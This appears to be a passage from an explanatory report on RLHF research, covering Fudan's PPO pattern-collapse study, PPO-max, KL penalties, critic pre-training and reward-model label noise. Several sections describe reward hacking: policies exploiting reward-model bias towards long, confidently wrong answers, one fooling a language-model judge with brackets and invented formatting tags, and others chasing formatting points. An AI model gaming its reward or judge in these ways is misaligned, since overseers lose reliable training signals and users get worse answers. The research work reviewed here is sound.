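Testing a finished model can't fill this gap either. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics. Such an audit can reveal how a model answers, but only the training data would show whether an evasive reply came from filtered pre-training text, SFT examples or RLHF.

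Baichuan's labelling rules would be the most useful evidence. Under the interim measures, a provider must explain such rules to government inspectors on request, but the inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential.

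## Why did PPO training collapse in Fudan's experiments?

Fudan's policies collapsed because ordinary PPO kept reinforcing kinds of answers that the reward model scored highly but people did not prefer. Zheng and colleagues called this "pattern collapse" in the first part of *Secrets of RLHF* (July 2023), where they investigated why PPO so often fails on language models and how to notice the failure in time.

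According to Jiqizhixin, no complete Chinese study had yet examined how to train PPO stably or how it affects the alignment of language models. The InstructGPT paper listed the main settings that had worked for OpenAI on GPT-3, but other groups couldn't learn from them what a failing run looks like.

### The models and the data

The team trained two seven-billion-parameter reward models, one for English and one for Chinese. The English model started from LLaMA and learned from 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The Chinese model started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA further pre-trained on Chinese text. The team hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs for it, 31,000 for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. Of these, 30,000 were used for training, 3,000 for testing and the rest for validation. Both models used InstructGPT's loss, plus a second loss for predicting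 the text of the preferred answer.

Most of the PPO experiments were in Chinese. The policy started from a seven-billion-parameter SFT model trained on a million filtered instruction examples, and PPO then used 20,000 helpfulness queries and 8,000 harmlessness queries. The policy's learning rate was 5×10⁻⁷, half of what Alibaba and Zhipu used, so an unusually high learning rate probably doesn't explain the failures. To save time, the team ran most comparisons on a random subset of the Chinese data and stopped them once it had seen enough.

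Zheng and colleagues call the version that failed "vanilla PPO" but don't list everything in it. It probably had no KL penalty, since the study tests that penalty as one of several additions. In the later slides *大语言模型对齐技术* ("alignment techniques for large language models"), co-author Huang also lists a per-token KL penalty among the features of PPO-max, the team's improved version. If so, the runs that collapsed had less protection against drift than InstructGPT did. PPO's clip would not have made up for the missing penalty, because it doesn't limit drift over many batches.

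### How a run goes wrong

At the start of training, the SFT model writes varied answers and the reward model ranks most of them sensibly. Some of the reward model's mistakes favour a recognisable pattern, such as a long answer full of confident detail. PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they deserve their scores. Soon more of the policy's answers follow the pattern, and PPO reinforces it further.

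Zheng and colleagues found that an over-optimised policy produces answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so a high score means little. The average reward keeps rising and the training losses settle, as they also do in a successful run. But when people and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the SFT model, the higher rewards did not correspond to better answers.

The losses give no warning of the collapse. The critic's loss measures how well it predicts the reward model's scores, not whether those scores are right. A policy that repeats one pattern may even make the scores easier to predict. The policy's loss is no better a guide, because it depends on whether each token did better or worse than the critic expected.

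The distribution of rewards was more informative than the average. The team scored answers to a held-out sample of prompts at different points in training. The distribution kept the same shape while training was stable, but after the collapse it had a long tail, with some answers scoring far from the rest. If 100 answers each score 1 and then 10 of them rise to 11, the average doubles to 2 even though the other 90 have not improved.

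Zheng and colleagues argue that different prompts have different upper limits on reward. A question about someone's date of birth has a short correct answer, and once the policy gives it, the reward can rise little further without exploiting flaws in the reward model. They conclude that the best version of the policy should appear before the collapse, so the last saved version may be one of the worst even though it has the highest reward.

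### Three measures that do not depend on the reward model

The team compared good and bad runs to find measures that distinguished them, and chose perplexity, answer length and KL divergence from the SFT model. None of these is calculated using the reward model, so they can reveal when a policy is raising its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Perplexity shows how uncertain the policy is about the words in its own answers:

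perplexity = exp( −average of log π(token) )

Perplexity is 4 when the policy gives its chosen tokens a typical probability of 0.25, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. It is 1.5 when the typical probability is 0.67. In Fudan's collapsed runs, perplexity fell while answers became uniformly longer. The policy had probably learned a template, since it was writing long answers while nearly certain of every word.

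The following run uses invented numbers for illustration and is not one of Fudan's. The last column gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which people prefer the policy's answer to the SFT model's.

| Training step | Average reward | Tokens per answer | Perplexity | KL divergence | People prefer the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 200 | 4.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.8 | 220 | 3.7 | 3 | 57% |
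| 600 | 1.2 | 250 | 3.4 | 8 | 60% |
| 1,200 | 2.9 | 450 | 1.6 | 60 | 38% |

The model from step 1,200 has the higher reward, but its other measures give a developer reason to check it before keeping it. Between steps 600 and 1,200, the answers nearly double in length, the perplexity halves and the KL divergence rises more than sevenfold. Longer answers explain some of the rise in KL, because the divergence is summed over all the tokens in an answer. At the earlier rate per token, a 450-token answer would have a KL of about 14. The actual figure is 60, so the policy has also changed which tokens it chooses. The developer should read some answers and ask people to compare the saved models, and would find that the one from step 600 is better.

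Each measure can also change for harmless reasons. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and a policy that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in a standard way will have low perplexity on those requests. Zheng and colleagues saw similar early changes in length and perplexity under every method they tried, including the stable ones, and suspected that these changes reflected a bias in the reward model. A sharp change in several measures at once, especially late in a run, is therefore a better sign of collapse than early changes are.

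KL divergence needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic had found that reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of KL divergence, which would let developers predict one from the other, but Fudan found the relationship weak in its smaller models. Some important changes also barely raise KL divergence, such as ChatGLM no longer giving its own name correctly.

The study is also somewhat inconsistent about perplexity. The main text links collapse to lower perplexity, while one caption describes a run in which all the measures were still rising as likely to collapse later. The study gives no numerical thresholds, so another group would have to learn what is normal for its own model. The measures are useful only for spotting serious trouble. Zheng and colleagues found it hard to tell which of two similar policies was better, and they still wanted an indicator that could predict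 the final model's quality.

### What the reward models got wrong

To see what a policy might exploit, the team looked at the test pairs where the reward models' scores differed most from human preferences. In Chinese, the reward model scored notably longer answers higher, and these often contained invented facts. One question asked who Zou Kai was. The answer people preferred correctly described the Olympic gymnast, born in Sichuan in 1988. The reward model gave a significantly higher score to a longer answer that wrongly said he was born in Hunan in 1981, credited him with competing at the Sydney Olympics and called him the most successful gymnast in Chinese history.

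The English reward model had a different weakness. It gave low scores to answers that admitted they lacked information, and high scores to false answers that sounded helpful. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the answer labelled as better asked for more details. The other confidently described kleicha as a porridge and offered a link to a recipe. Neither answer is much use, which is probably why the pair was hard to score. These English and Chinese examples are the worst cases, and the study doesn't report how common such errors were. But the Chinese errors fit the collapse well, because the Chinese policies also drifted towards longer answers.

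Length turned out to be a general problem. In a follow-up, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) from the same Fudan group scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that longer answers tended to score much higher. In the same month, in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain remained when they compared only answers of similar length. The remaining share was 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, 27% on a set of conversations, and 2% on WebGPT, a set of general questions with human labels.

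Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges used in place of human raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. So a policy can win comparisons largely by writing more. Because judges may prefer longer answers, neither greater length nor a higher win rate is as reliable a guide to whether training has failed or succeeded.

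### Why 200 steps of reward training were not enough

Fudan trained its reward models for 1,000 steps, slightly more than one pass through the data. Their accuracy rose quickly for about 200 steps, then improved much more slowly. At 200 steps it was already comparable to the accuracy after a full pass, but when the team used the 200-step model for PPO, the results were unsatisfactory. The team concluded that accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of a reward model.

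Zheng and colleagues don't describe what went wrong in that run or explain why. The critic may have contributed, since it started as a copy of the reward model and so would also have been less well trained. But it probably wasn't the main reason, because the team reached similar results in other experiments where the critic started from the SFT model.

A later theory offers a better explanation. Accuracy counts only whether the better answer gets the higher score, and ignores the size of the gap. Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely answers at 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them at 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the variance of the second model's scores is a hundred times smaller. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance slows training down:

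minimum training time ∝ (reward variance)^(−1/3)

All else equal, a hundredfold drop in variance makes the minimum time about 4.6 times as long. Multiplying all the scores by ten would fix this simple case, but it would not help much with a reward model that separates terrible answers from decent ones but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, and found that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can work less well than training with a less accurate one.

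Fudan's 200-step model may have had this problem and learned the rankings while the gaps between its scores were still small. The study doesn't report the variance, so this is a guess. Another possibility is that the two reward models were equally accurate on the test pairs, which came from the same source as the training pairs, but not on the new answers PPO produced.

### What was already known, and what Fudan added

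OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had described the basic failure three years earlier. Researchers trained policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had people judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, quality fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

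Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then measured the effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the human. Its choices trained smaller reward models, which in turn trained policies, mostly without a KL penalty. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose and then fell:

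gold score = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, then falls back to zero, the starting model's score, at about 148. Whatever the constants, the formula implies that the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues used answer length to illustrate the cause. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

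Pattern collapse is the same phenomenon. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so PPO is not the only cause.

There is less agreement about the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping and gave no better gold score at the same distance from the starting model, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. The Fudan team came to regard the penalty as essential for stability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough, because a policy could then earn an enormous reward without being any more useful than the original model. Fudan's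 rewards also had a long tail, but in the scores of a policy that had already collapsed, whereas the theorem concerns errors on the original model's answers. When Kwa and colleagues tested real reward models, the errors appeared to be light-tailed.

Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold score, which a group training a real chatbot doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues at Fudan offered more practical measures, which could be recorded during training with almost no extra computation. They used these measures to compare many versions of PPO on an open model small enough for university groups to afford. They also published their code, so others could track the same measures.

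Outsiders could not repeat the Chinese experiments exactly. The *MOSS-RLHF* page provides the SFT model, reward model and final policy for English, but only the reward model for Chinese, so users must supply their own Chinese SFT model. A different starting model could collapse at a different point or in a different pattern.

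## What is PPO-max, and how well did it work?

PPO-max is the combination of PPO settings that Zheng and colleagues at Fudan found most stable for language models. Its most important part is a fairly strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model. PPO-max let the team train for 10,000 steps without pattern collapse. People clearly preferred the resulting English model to its SFT version on harmful requests, and by a smaller margin on ordinary ones.

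The team chose the settings mainly by comparing training curves for reward, answer length, perplexity and KL divergence. The study reports no human win rates for individual settings, so these comparisons are better evidence about stability than about answer quality.

### Rescaling rewards and advantages

Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of past rewards. Training went wrong in the same way with and without it. This contradicted earlier research on PPO, but it makes sense if the problem is a few answers with exaggerated scores, because dividing every score by the same number leaves those scores just as large relative to the rest.

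Normalising and clipping the rewards worked better:

new reward = clip( (r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ )

The mean and standard deviation come from rewards seen so far in training, and δ is the largest value allowed. Suppose the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and δ is 0.3. An answer that scores 1.2 is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so its new reward is capped at 0.3. An answer that scores 2.5 is 3 standard deviations above the mean and also gets 0.3. The cap stops the policy from earning extra reward by finding answers with absurdly high scores, but it also removes the extra reward for answers that really are much better.

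This kept training stable for a while. But with δ at 0.3, all the curves were still rising when the run ended, and the team expected a collapse later. Looser clipping let the policy change more and earn higher rewards in the second half of training, but higher rewards did not mean that people liked its answers more. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended combining loose clipping with some other restraint.

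They also tried normalising and clipping the advantages, which PPO calculates after the critic has made its predictions. This had a similar effect, but the clipping threshold was harder to choose, so they preferred to normalise and clip the rewards. Combining several of these methods could backfire, because changes to the advantages interfered with clipping the critic's updates. PPO-max normalises and clips the rewards and also clips the critic's loss, which isn't one of the two combinations that the study says converged. The KL penalty may make this combination safe, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

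Alibaba researchers later tested normalisation more systematically. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. They found that dividing by the standard deviation can destabilise training when nearly all the answers get the same reward. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0, the standard deviation is only 0.33. Dividing by it changes the wrong answer's advantage from −0.9 to −2.6, so one mistake on an easy problem has a very large effect.

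Not dividing by the standard deviation helped on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. The most reliable method was to subtract the average for answers to the same problem, then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Fudan's running statistics also cover many prompts, so they probably avoid the worst of this issue. Zhipu had trained stably without rescaling rewards or advantages, so normalisation looks like a sensible precaution that some groups can do without.

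### The KL penalty and its alternatives

Clipping the rewards made training more stable, but Zheng and colleagues found that longer training also needed a direct limit on how far the policy could drift. They applied the KL penalty at every token:

token reward = r_t − η · log( π(token) / π_SFT(token) )

The reward model's score, r_t, is applied only at the last token, while the penalty applies throughout the answer. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the SFT model gives it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.1. With η at 0.05, the value the team used in its main comparison, the penalty for that token is 0.055.

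The penalty visibly corrected the later part of training, when other runs were drifting. The team tried several weights and found that weaker penalties produced higher rewards and moved the policy further from the SFT model. With a suitable penalty, answers improved considerably while the KL divergence stayed close to zero, so RLHF could improve the model without changing it much. Training still fluctuated somewhat early on at every weight.

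The team found one way to remove that fluctuation by changing what PPO compares the policy with. PPO normally compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. In this test, the team fixed the comparison to the reference model, which was like learning from an unlimited store of old answers. This did less harm than expected and caused only some fluctuation late in training. Combining it with the KL penalty made training even steadier but produced a worse final policy. PPO-max instead keeps only a small store of recent answers.

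Another possible restraint is an entropy bonus. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible tokens, so the bonus should discourage the policy from settling into a template. In practice, training tended to push the bonus as high as possible, so the team had to cap it, and changing the cap by only 10% made training fail. Even a well-tuned bonus had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty.

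Changing PPO's clip range made little difference, and no setting kept training stable the way the KL penalty did. *DAPO* (2025), a later paper on mathematical reasoning by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, found that the clip range could affect accuracy. The usual range of 0.2 restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. *DAPO* reports that raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept answers more varied and raised the score on a mathematics competition by two points.

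Liu and colleagues found that this change helped models that had already been trained further after pre-training, but did little for base models or made them worse. The best upper limit was 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger one. Both sets of results could be right, because these tests measured accuracy on mathematics problems, while Fudan was trying to stop a chat model from exploiting its reward model.

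### Why Fudan and Anthropic disagreed about the penalty

Anthropic had set the KL weight to 0.001 and thought that such a small penalty probably had very little influence during most of training and might be unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues overstate this when they write that Anthropic found no significant effect. Fudan's weight was 50 times larger. At a KL divergence of 20, Fudan's policy would lose 1.0 from its reward and Anthropic's would lose 0.02. The larger penalty could therefore be essential even if the smaller one does almost nothing.

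The weights are also hard to compare because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving the penalty's weight. Anthropic used the reward model's scores directly, while PPO-max normalises them first.

Even so, Anthropic trained successfully with almost no penalty, and Fudan could not. One possible reason is model size, since Fudan's policy and reward models had seven billion parameters, while Anthropic's largest had 52 billion. Anthropic had found that larger reward models were harder to exploit and that smaller policies were generally harder to keep stable. Anthropic also stopped some runs early because they became unstable.

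Fudan also used less data for its Chinese reward model, training it on 30,000 comparisons, less than a fifth of Anthropic's number. Its English reward model learned from Anthropic's public comparisons, but most of those involved answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so a seven-billion-parameter policy may write answers unlike most of the reward model's training data. A less reliable reward model gives the policy more errors to exploit, so limiting drift matters more. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it directly, and Fudan did not vary the size of its models in these experiments.

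OpenAI's results are closer to Fudan's. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with a KL penalty weight of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with a weight of 0 or 2. The penalty helped even though they were also mixing in pre-training text, which was another safeguard for the policy.

### Does the KL penalty still help?

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models with and without the penalty, using both learned rewards and rewards calculated by a rule. They used a method that has no critic, so they tested the penalty rather than PPO-max.

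| Source of the reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, general instructions | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model, general instructions | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model, general instructions | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Rule, school mathematics | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, school mathematics | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
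| Language model as judge, school mathematics | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge, school mathematics | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The figures for general instructions are win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The mathematics figures are the share of problems solved.

With a learned reward model, the penalty helped at all three sizes but was not always essential. Training without it still raised the largest model's win rate from 26.3% after SFT to 44.2%. With a language model as judge, leaving out the penalty could make the model much worse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% afterwards. In similar runs with the smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge by adding brackets and invented formatting tags.

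With rule-based rewards the penalty made no real difference to one model and clearly hurt the other. When a mathematics problem has a known solution, a short program can check the final answer against it, so the policy can't raise its reward with a confident tone or extra paragraphs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists this as one of three advantages of checkable rewards and notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. No program can reliably decide whether a reply to someone with depression was helpful, so developers still need a reward model that predicts human preferences.

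ByteDance's 2025 paper *DAPO* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. It drops the KL penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, whereas RLHF aims to adjust a model without changing it too much. The system scored 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, compared with 30% for a simpler method. But the paper doesn't report how much of this gain came from removing the penalty, so the result shows only that training can succeed without it.

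In another ByteDance study, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues also set the penalty to zero. They argued that a policy can't exploit a rule the way it can exploit a general reward model. That argument supports Fudan's use of the penalty in RLHF, where the reward comes from such a model.

Policies can exploit rule-based rewards too. Many training setups give points for both a correct answer and correct formatting. Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy could focus on the easier formatting points and so solve fewer problems. In another experiment with a rule-based reward, further training without any restraint slightly improved accuracy on easy problems but reduced it on harder ones.

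There may also be better restraints than Fudan's KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues penalised steep changes in the reward instead of distance from the starting model. They reasoned that small changes to a policy exploiting an error would sharply lower its reward. The three-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2% with their method, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including useful ones. In its tests, a stronger penalty reduced both drift and exploration.

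*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a policy that stays close to the reference model still learns from the same faulty reward, so improving the reward would address the cause more directly. This is a good argument for better reward models, but a small group that can't afford more comparisons may still get more from adjusting the penalty. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most modern RLHF implementations use a KL penalty with a fixed weight.

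### Where the policy and critic start

Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on a policy that had been pre-trained but had not gone through SFT. The policy lost much of its ability to write coherent language, and they concluded that SFT was indispensable.

That conclusion now looks too broad. *DAPO* used reinforcement learning to raise the AIME score of a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters from near zero to 50%. The model was larger and newer than Fudan's, and a program could recognise a correct answer whatever its style. Fudan's reward model was trained on ordinary chatbot answers and may have given meaningless scores to a base model's rambling text. SFT is probably still a good idea for a small chatbot trained with a learned reward.

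The critic's starting point mattered less. The team started it either as a copy of the reward model or from the SFT model with a new, random output layer. Early training differed, but the final results were similar. Training the critic alone before the first policy update made training steadier, and Zheng and colleagues recommended this as a standard first step.

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model seems natural because both produce scores. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends this to improve the policy's first updates, and mentions that the copied model gives negative values to most tokens before the last. Yuan and colleagues later showed why those low values can be harmful. A critic should predict how good an answer will be when it is finished, but a reward model learns to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores.

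Suppose a four-token answer earns a reward of 0.5, and a critic copied from the reward model predicts −1.0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 before the four tokens. Each of the first three tokens appears to raise the expected reward by 0.5. With λ at 0.95, the advantages are 1.43, 0.98, 0.50 and 0. A good critic would have predicted about 0.5 from the start, so all the advantages would be close to zero. PPO therefore reinforces the early tokens only because of the critic's error. In ByteDance's experiments, this made the answers much shorter, and the model lost the long reasoning it needed.

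The result looks like the opposite of Fudan's collapse, in which answers became longer as the policy exploited errors in the reward model. ByteDance's reward came from a rule that did not depend on length, so errors in the critic are the more likely cause of its result.

Pre-training the critic had a large effect. With an 8,000-token limit, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of AIME problems and PPO with a pre-trained critic solved 29.4%. The full method, VC-PPO, also used a different λ for the policy than for the critic, and solved 41.9%. More pre-training wasn't always better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, models whose critics had been pre-trained for 50, 100 and 150 steps solved 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% of the problems, respectively. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the longest pre-training run had led to overfitting. *VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance method, kept the pre-training step.

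Several studies from 2026 support the same advice:

- *EVPO* (2026) reports consistent improvements on two puzzle games after training the critic alone for 200 steps.
- In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model without this step scored about nine points lower on a question-answering test.
- *T1* (2026) measures how much of the variation in rewards the critic can predict, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. An untrained critic started at −33.6 and was below 0 for 30 of 58 recorded steps, while a pre-trained one stayed between 0.71 and 0.86.

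The critic also needs long, correct answers to learn from during pre-training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, found that a policy writes few of these early in training. They therefore pre-trained the critic on answers from several policies of different strengths, and used the method on models with up to 397 billion parameters. They also raised the limit on the critic's gradients from 1 to 10, because large gradients from its new output layer were shrinking the updates to the rest of the network. Fudan had seen no clear difference between gradient limits, but with much smaller models and shorter answers.

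These later tests involve games, software tools and problems with checkable answers, so they don't measure the benefit for a chatbot. But a critic has to make useful predictions whether its rewards come from a program or a reward model. So, at least when answers are long, the tests support Fudan's advice to pre-train the critic more than its finding that the critic's starting point hardly matters.

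### The PPO-max recipe

PPO-max puts the preferred settings together in this order:

1. Copy the SFT model to make the policy and the reference, and copy the reward model to make the critic.
2. Train the critic alone before updating the policy.
3. Let the policy write answers, and keep only a small store of recent ones.
4. Score the answers, normalise the scores using the running mean and standard deviation, and clip them.
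5. Subtract the KL penalty at each token.
6. Calculate the advantages. The team set λ to 0.9 in its experiments, because predictions were unstable at 0 and noisy at 1.
7. Update the policy, with an extra loss on pre-training text to protect its other abilities. Update the critic with a clipped loss, and limit the size of the gradients.

The study doesn't give every value, such as the final limit on rewards, and refers readers to the code on the *MOSS-RLHF* page. Much of the recipe was familiar, since OpenAI had already used a KL penalty, pre-training text and a critic copied from the reward model. Fudan's contribution was to compare these and other settings on an open model and publish a combination that worked. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training framework, lists many of the same features, including normalised rewards and an initial period when only the critic learns. Their inclusion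 shows these settings became common practice, though not that the developers took them from Fudan.

Zheng and colleagues tested most settings while they were still developing PPO-max. Apart from some changes to the starting models, they did not test the finished version with each part removed in turn. The study therefore doesn't show whether reward clipping still matters once the KL penalty is in place, or whether a version with fewer parts would work just as well.

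### How good were the finished models?

The 10,000-step run met the team's main aim, because reward and the other measures stayed stable. To judge the answers, the team compared its PPO-max models with the SFT models on prompts not used in training.

| English prompts, human judges | Preferred PPO-max | Preferred SFT | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Ordinary requests | 44% | 30% | 26% |

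The improvement on harmful requests is very large. For example, when asked for a scam to use on old people, the SFT model suggested setting up a fake charity and explained how to collect the money, while the PPO-max model refused and described the harm the scam would do. The Chinese model also improved on both harmful and ordinary requests. GPT-4's ratings were broadly similar, with more ties on harmful requests and a larger advantage for PPO-max on ordinary ones.

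The 14-point lead on ordinary requests is less certain. The study doesn't give the number of test prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It also doesn't adjust for the length of the answers, though length is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 62% to 5%.

These comparisons show that RLHF improved on SFT, but not how much of the improvement came from PPO-max. To measure that, the team would have needed to compare the PPO-max model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The main evidence for PPO-max over simpler versions of PPO is that its training curves stayed stable for longer.

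The team also compared its models with ChatGPT on harmful requests only, with GPT-4 as the judge. In English, the SFT model lost 45% of comparisons and the PPO-max model lost 24%. In Chinese, the figures were 37% and 29%. The PPO-max model didn't necessarily win more often, because two models that both refuse a harmful request may tie.

Zheng and colleagues write in the introduction that PPO-max achieved "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT", but in the evaluation they write that their models "still lag behind" it. The second description fits the evidence better, because the comparison didn't cover helpfulness and PPO-max reduced the models' losses to ChatGPT without eliminating the gap. The introduction also mentions tests on models with 13 billion parameters, but the evaluation gives no separate results for them.

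The authors acknowledge several limits. They did not study how model size or the amount of data affects RLHF. They considered their preference data too small and uneven in quality to fully assess the reward model, and they relied mostly on human and GPT-4 judgments instead of a wide range of standard tests. They also focused on stable training, which doesn't guarantee a better final model.

On the C-Eval exam questions, the only standard test they reported, the Chinese model scored lower after PPO. Mixing pre-training text into PPO recovered part of the loss, as it had for OpenAI. The recipe for PPO-max includes that text, but the results list "PPO-max" and the version with pre-training text separately. The model labelled PPO-max in this test was therefore probably trained without it, and it is unclear from the study which version people judged in the preference tests.

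## What did Fudan's second study find about reward models?

In January 2024, six months after its PPO study, the Fudan group published a second study, on reward models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The group found that about a quarter of the human choices in HH-RLHF conflicted with the scores of reward models trained on those choices. When it corrected or softened the doubtful labels, PPO remained stable without a KL penalty, and the finished model handled harmful requests much better.

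The group wanted to fix two problems. First, the low agreement between annotators suggests that many labels are wrong or close to arbitrary. Second, a reward model learns from one set of answers, but PPO keeps changing the answers the reward model has to score. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model could barely distinguish between the newer answers. They studied both problems with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

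### Measuring preference strength

A label records which answer the annotator chose, but not how much better it was. To estimate that, the group trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, each in a different random order. For every pair, each model m gives a score gap, d_m, which is its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The group then took the mean and the standard deviation of the ten gaps:

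μ = (1/10) · Σ d_m, spread = √( (1/10) · Σ (d_m − μ)² )

With only three models and gaps of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, μ would be 2.5 and the spread 0.41. Wang and colleagues call μ the preference strength. A negative value means that the models, on average, prefer the answer the annotator rejected. Their examples from HH-RLHF include one of each kind:

| Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Strength | Spread |
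|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | A supposed address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The logistic function turns these strengths into probabilities that the annotator chose the better answer: 0.3%, 50% and 99.99%. The first label is almost certainly a mistake. In the second pair, neither answer is better, so the label would be close to random.

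### What weak and strong pairs teach

About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative strength. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers and a co-author from Baichuan, reported a figure of about 15% for OpenAI's summary comparisons.

The group then sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each part alone. Models trained on either of the two weakest parts did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two parts gave an accuracy of about 50%, and the other six gave much better results. The model trained on the strongest part wasn't the best of these. Its training loss fell quickly towards zero while its validation loss rose, probably because it had learned a superficial pattern that separates very good answers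 from very bad ones.

This experiment is partly circular. The weakest pairs are by definition those that contradict what the ten models learned from the other pairs, so a model trained only on them will learn roughly the opposite. That would happen whether the labels were mistakes or the real preferences of a minority.

As a more independent check, the researchers sorted the validation pairs by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the weakest group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 95.6% of the strongest. Strength is therefore related to label quality, but the weakest group is only about 3% of the validation set, and agreement rises towards half as negative strengths approach zero. Many of the pairs with a negative strength are therefore ambiguous rather than wrong, and 25% shouldn't be read as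 HH-RLHF's error rate.

### Flipping labels, softening them and adding a margin

The simplest remedy is to flip the labels of the weakest pairs. When the group flipped the labels in the bottom two parts and trained on each part alone, the results were about as good as with normal data.

Soft labels are more cautious. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, the loss becomes:

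loss = −(1 − α) · log p − α · log(1 − p)

Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 flips the label. With α at 0.2, the loss is lowest when p is 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. Widening the gap to 5 would roughly double the loss, from 0.50 to 1.01, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A small α still pushes the model towards a wrong label, but it limits how confident the model becomes.

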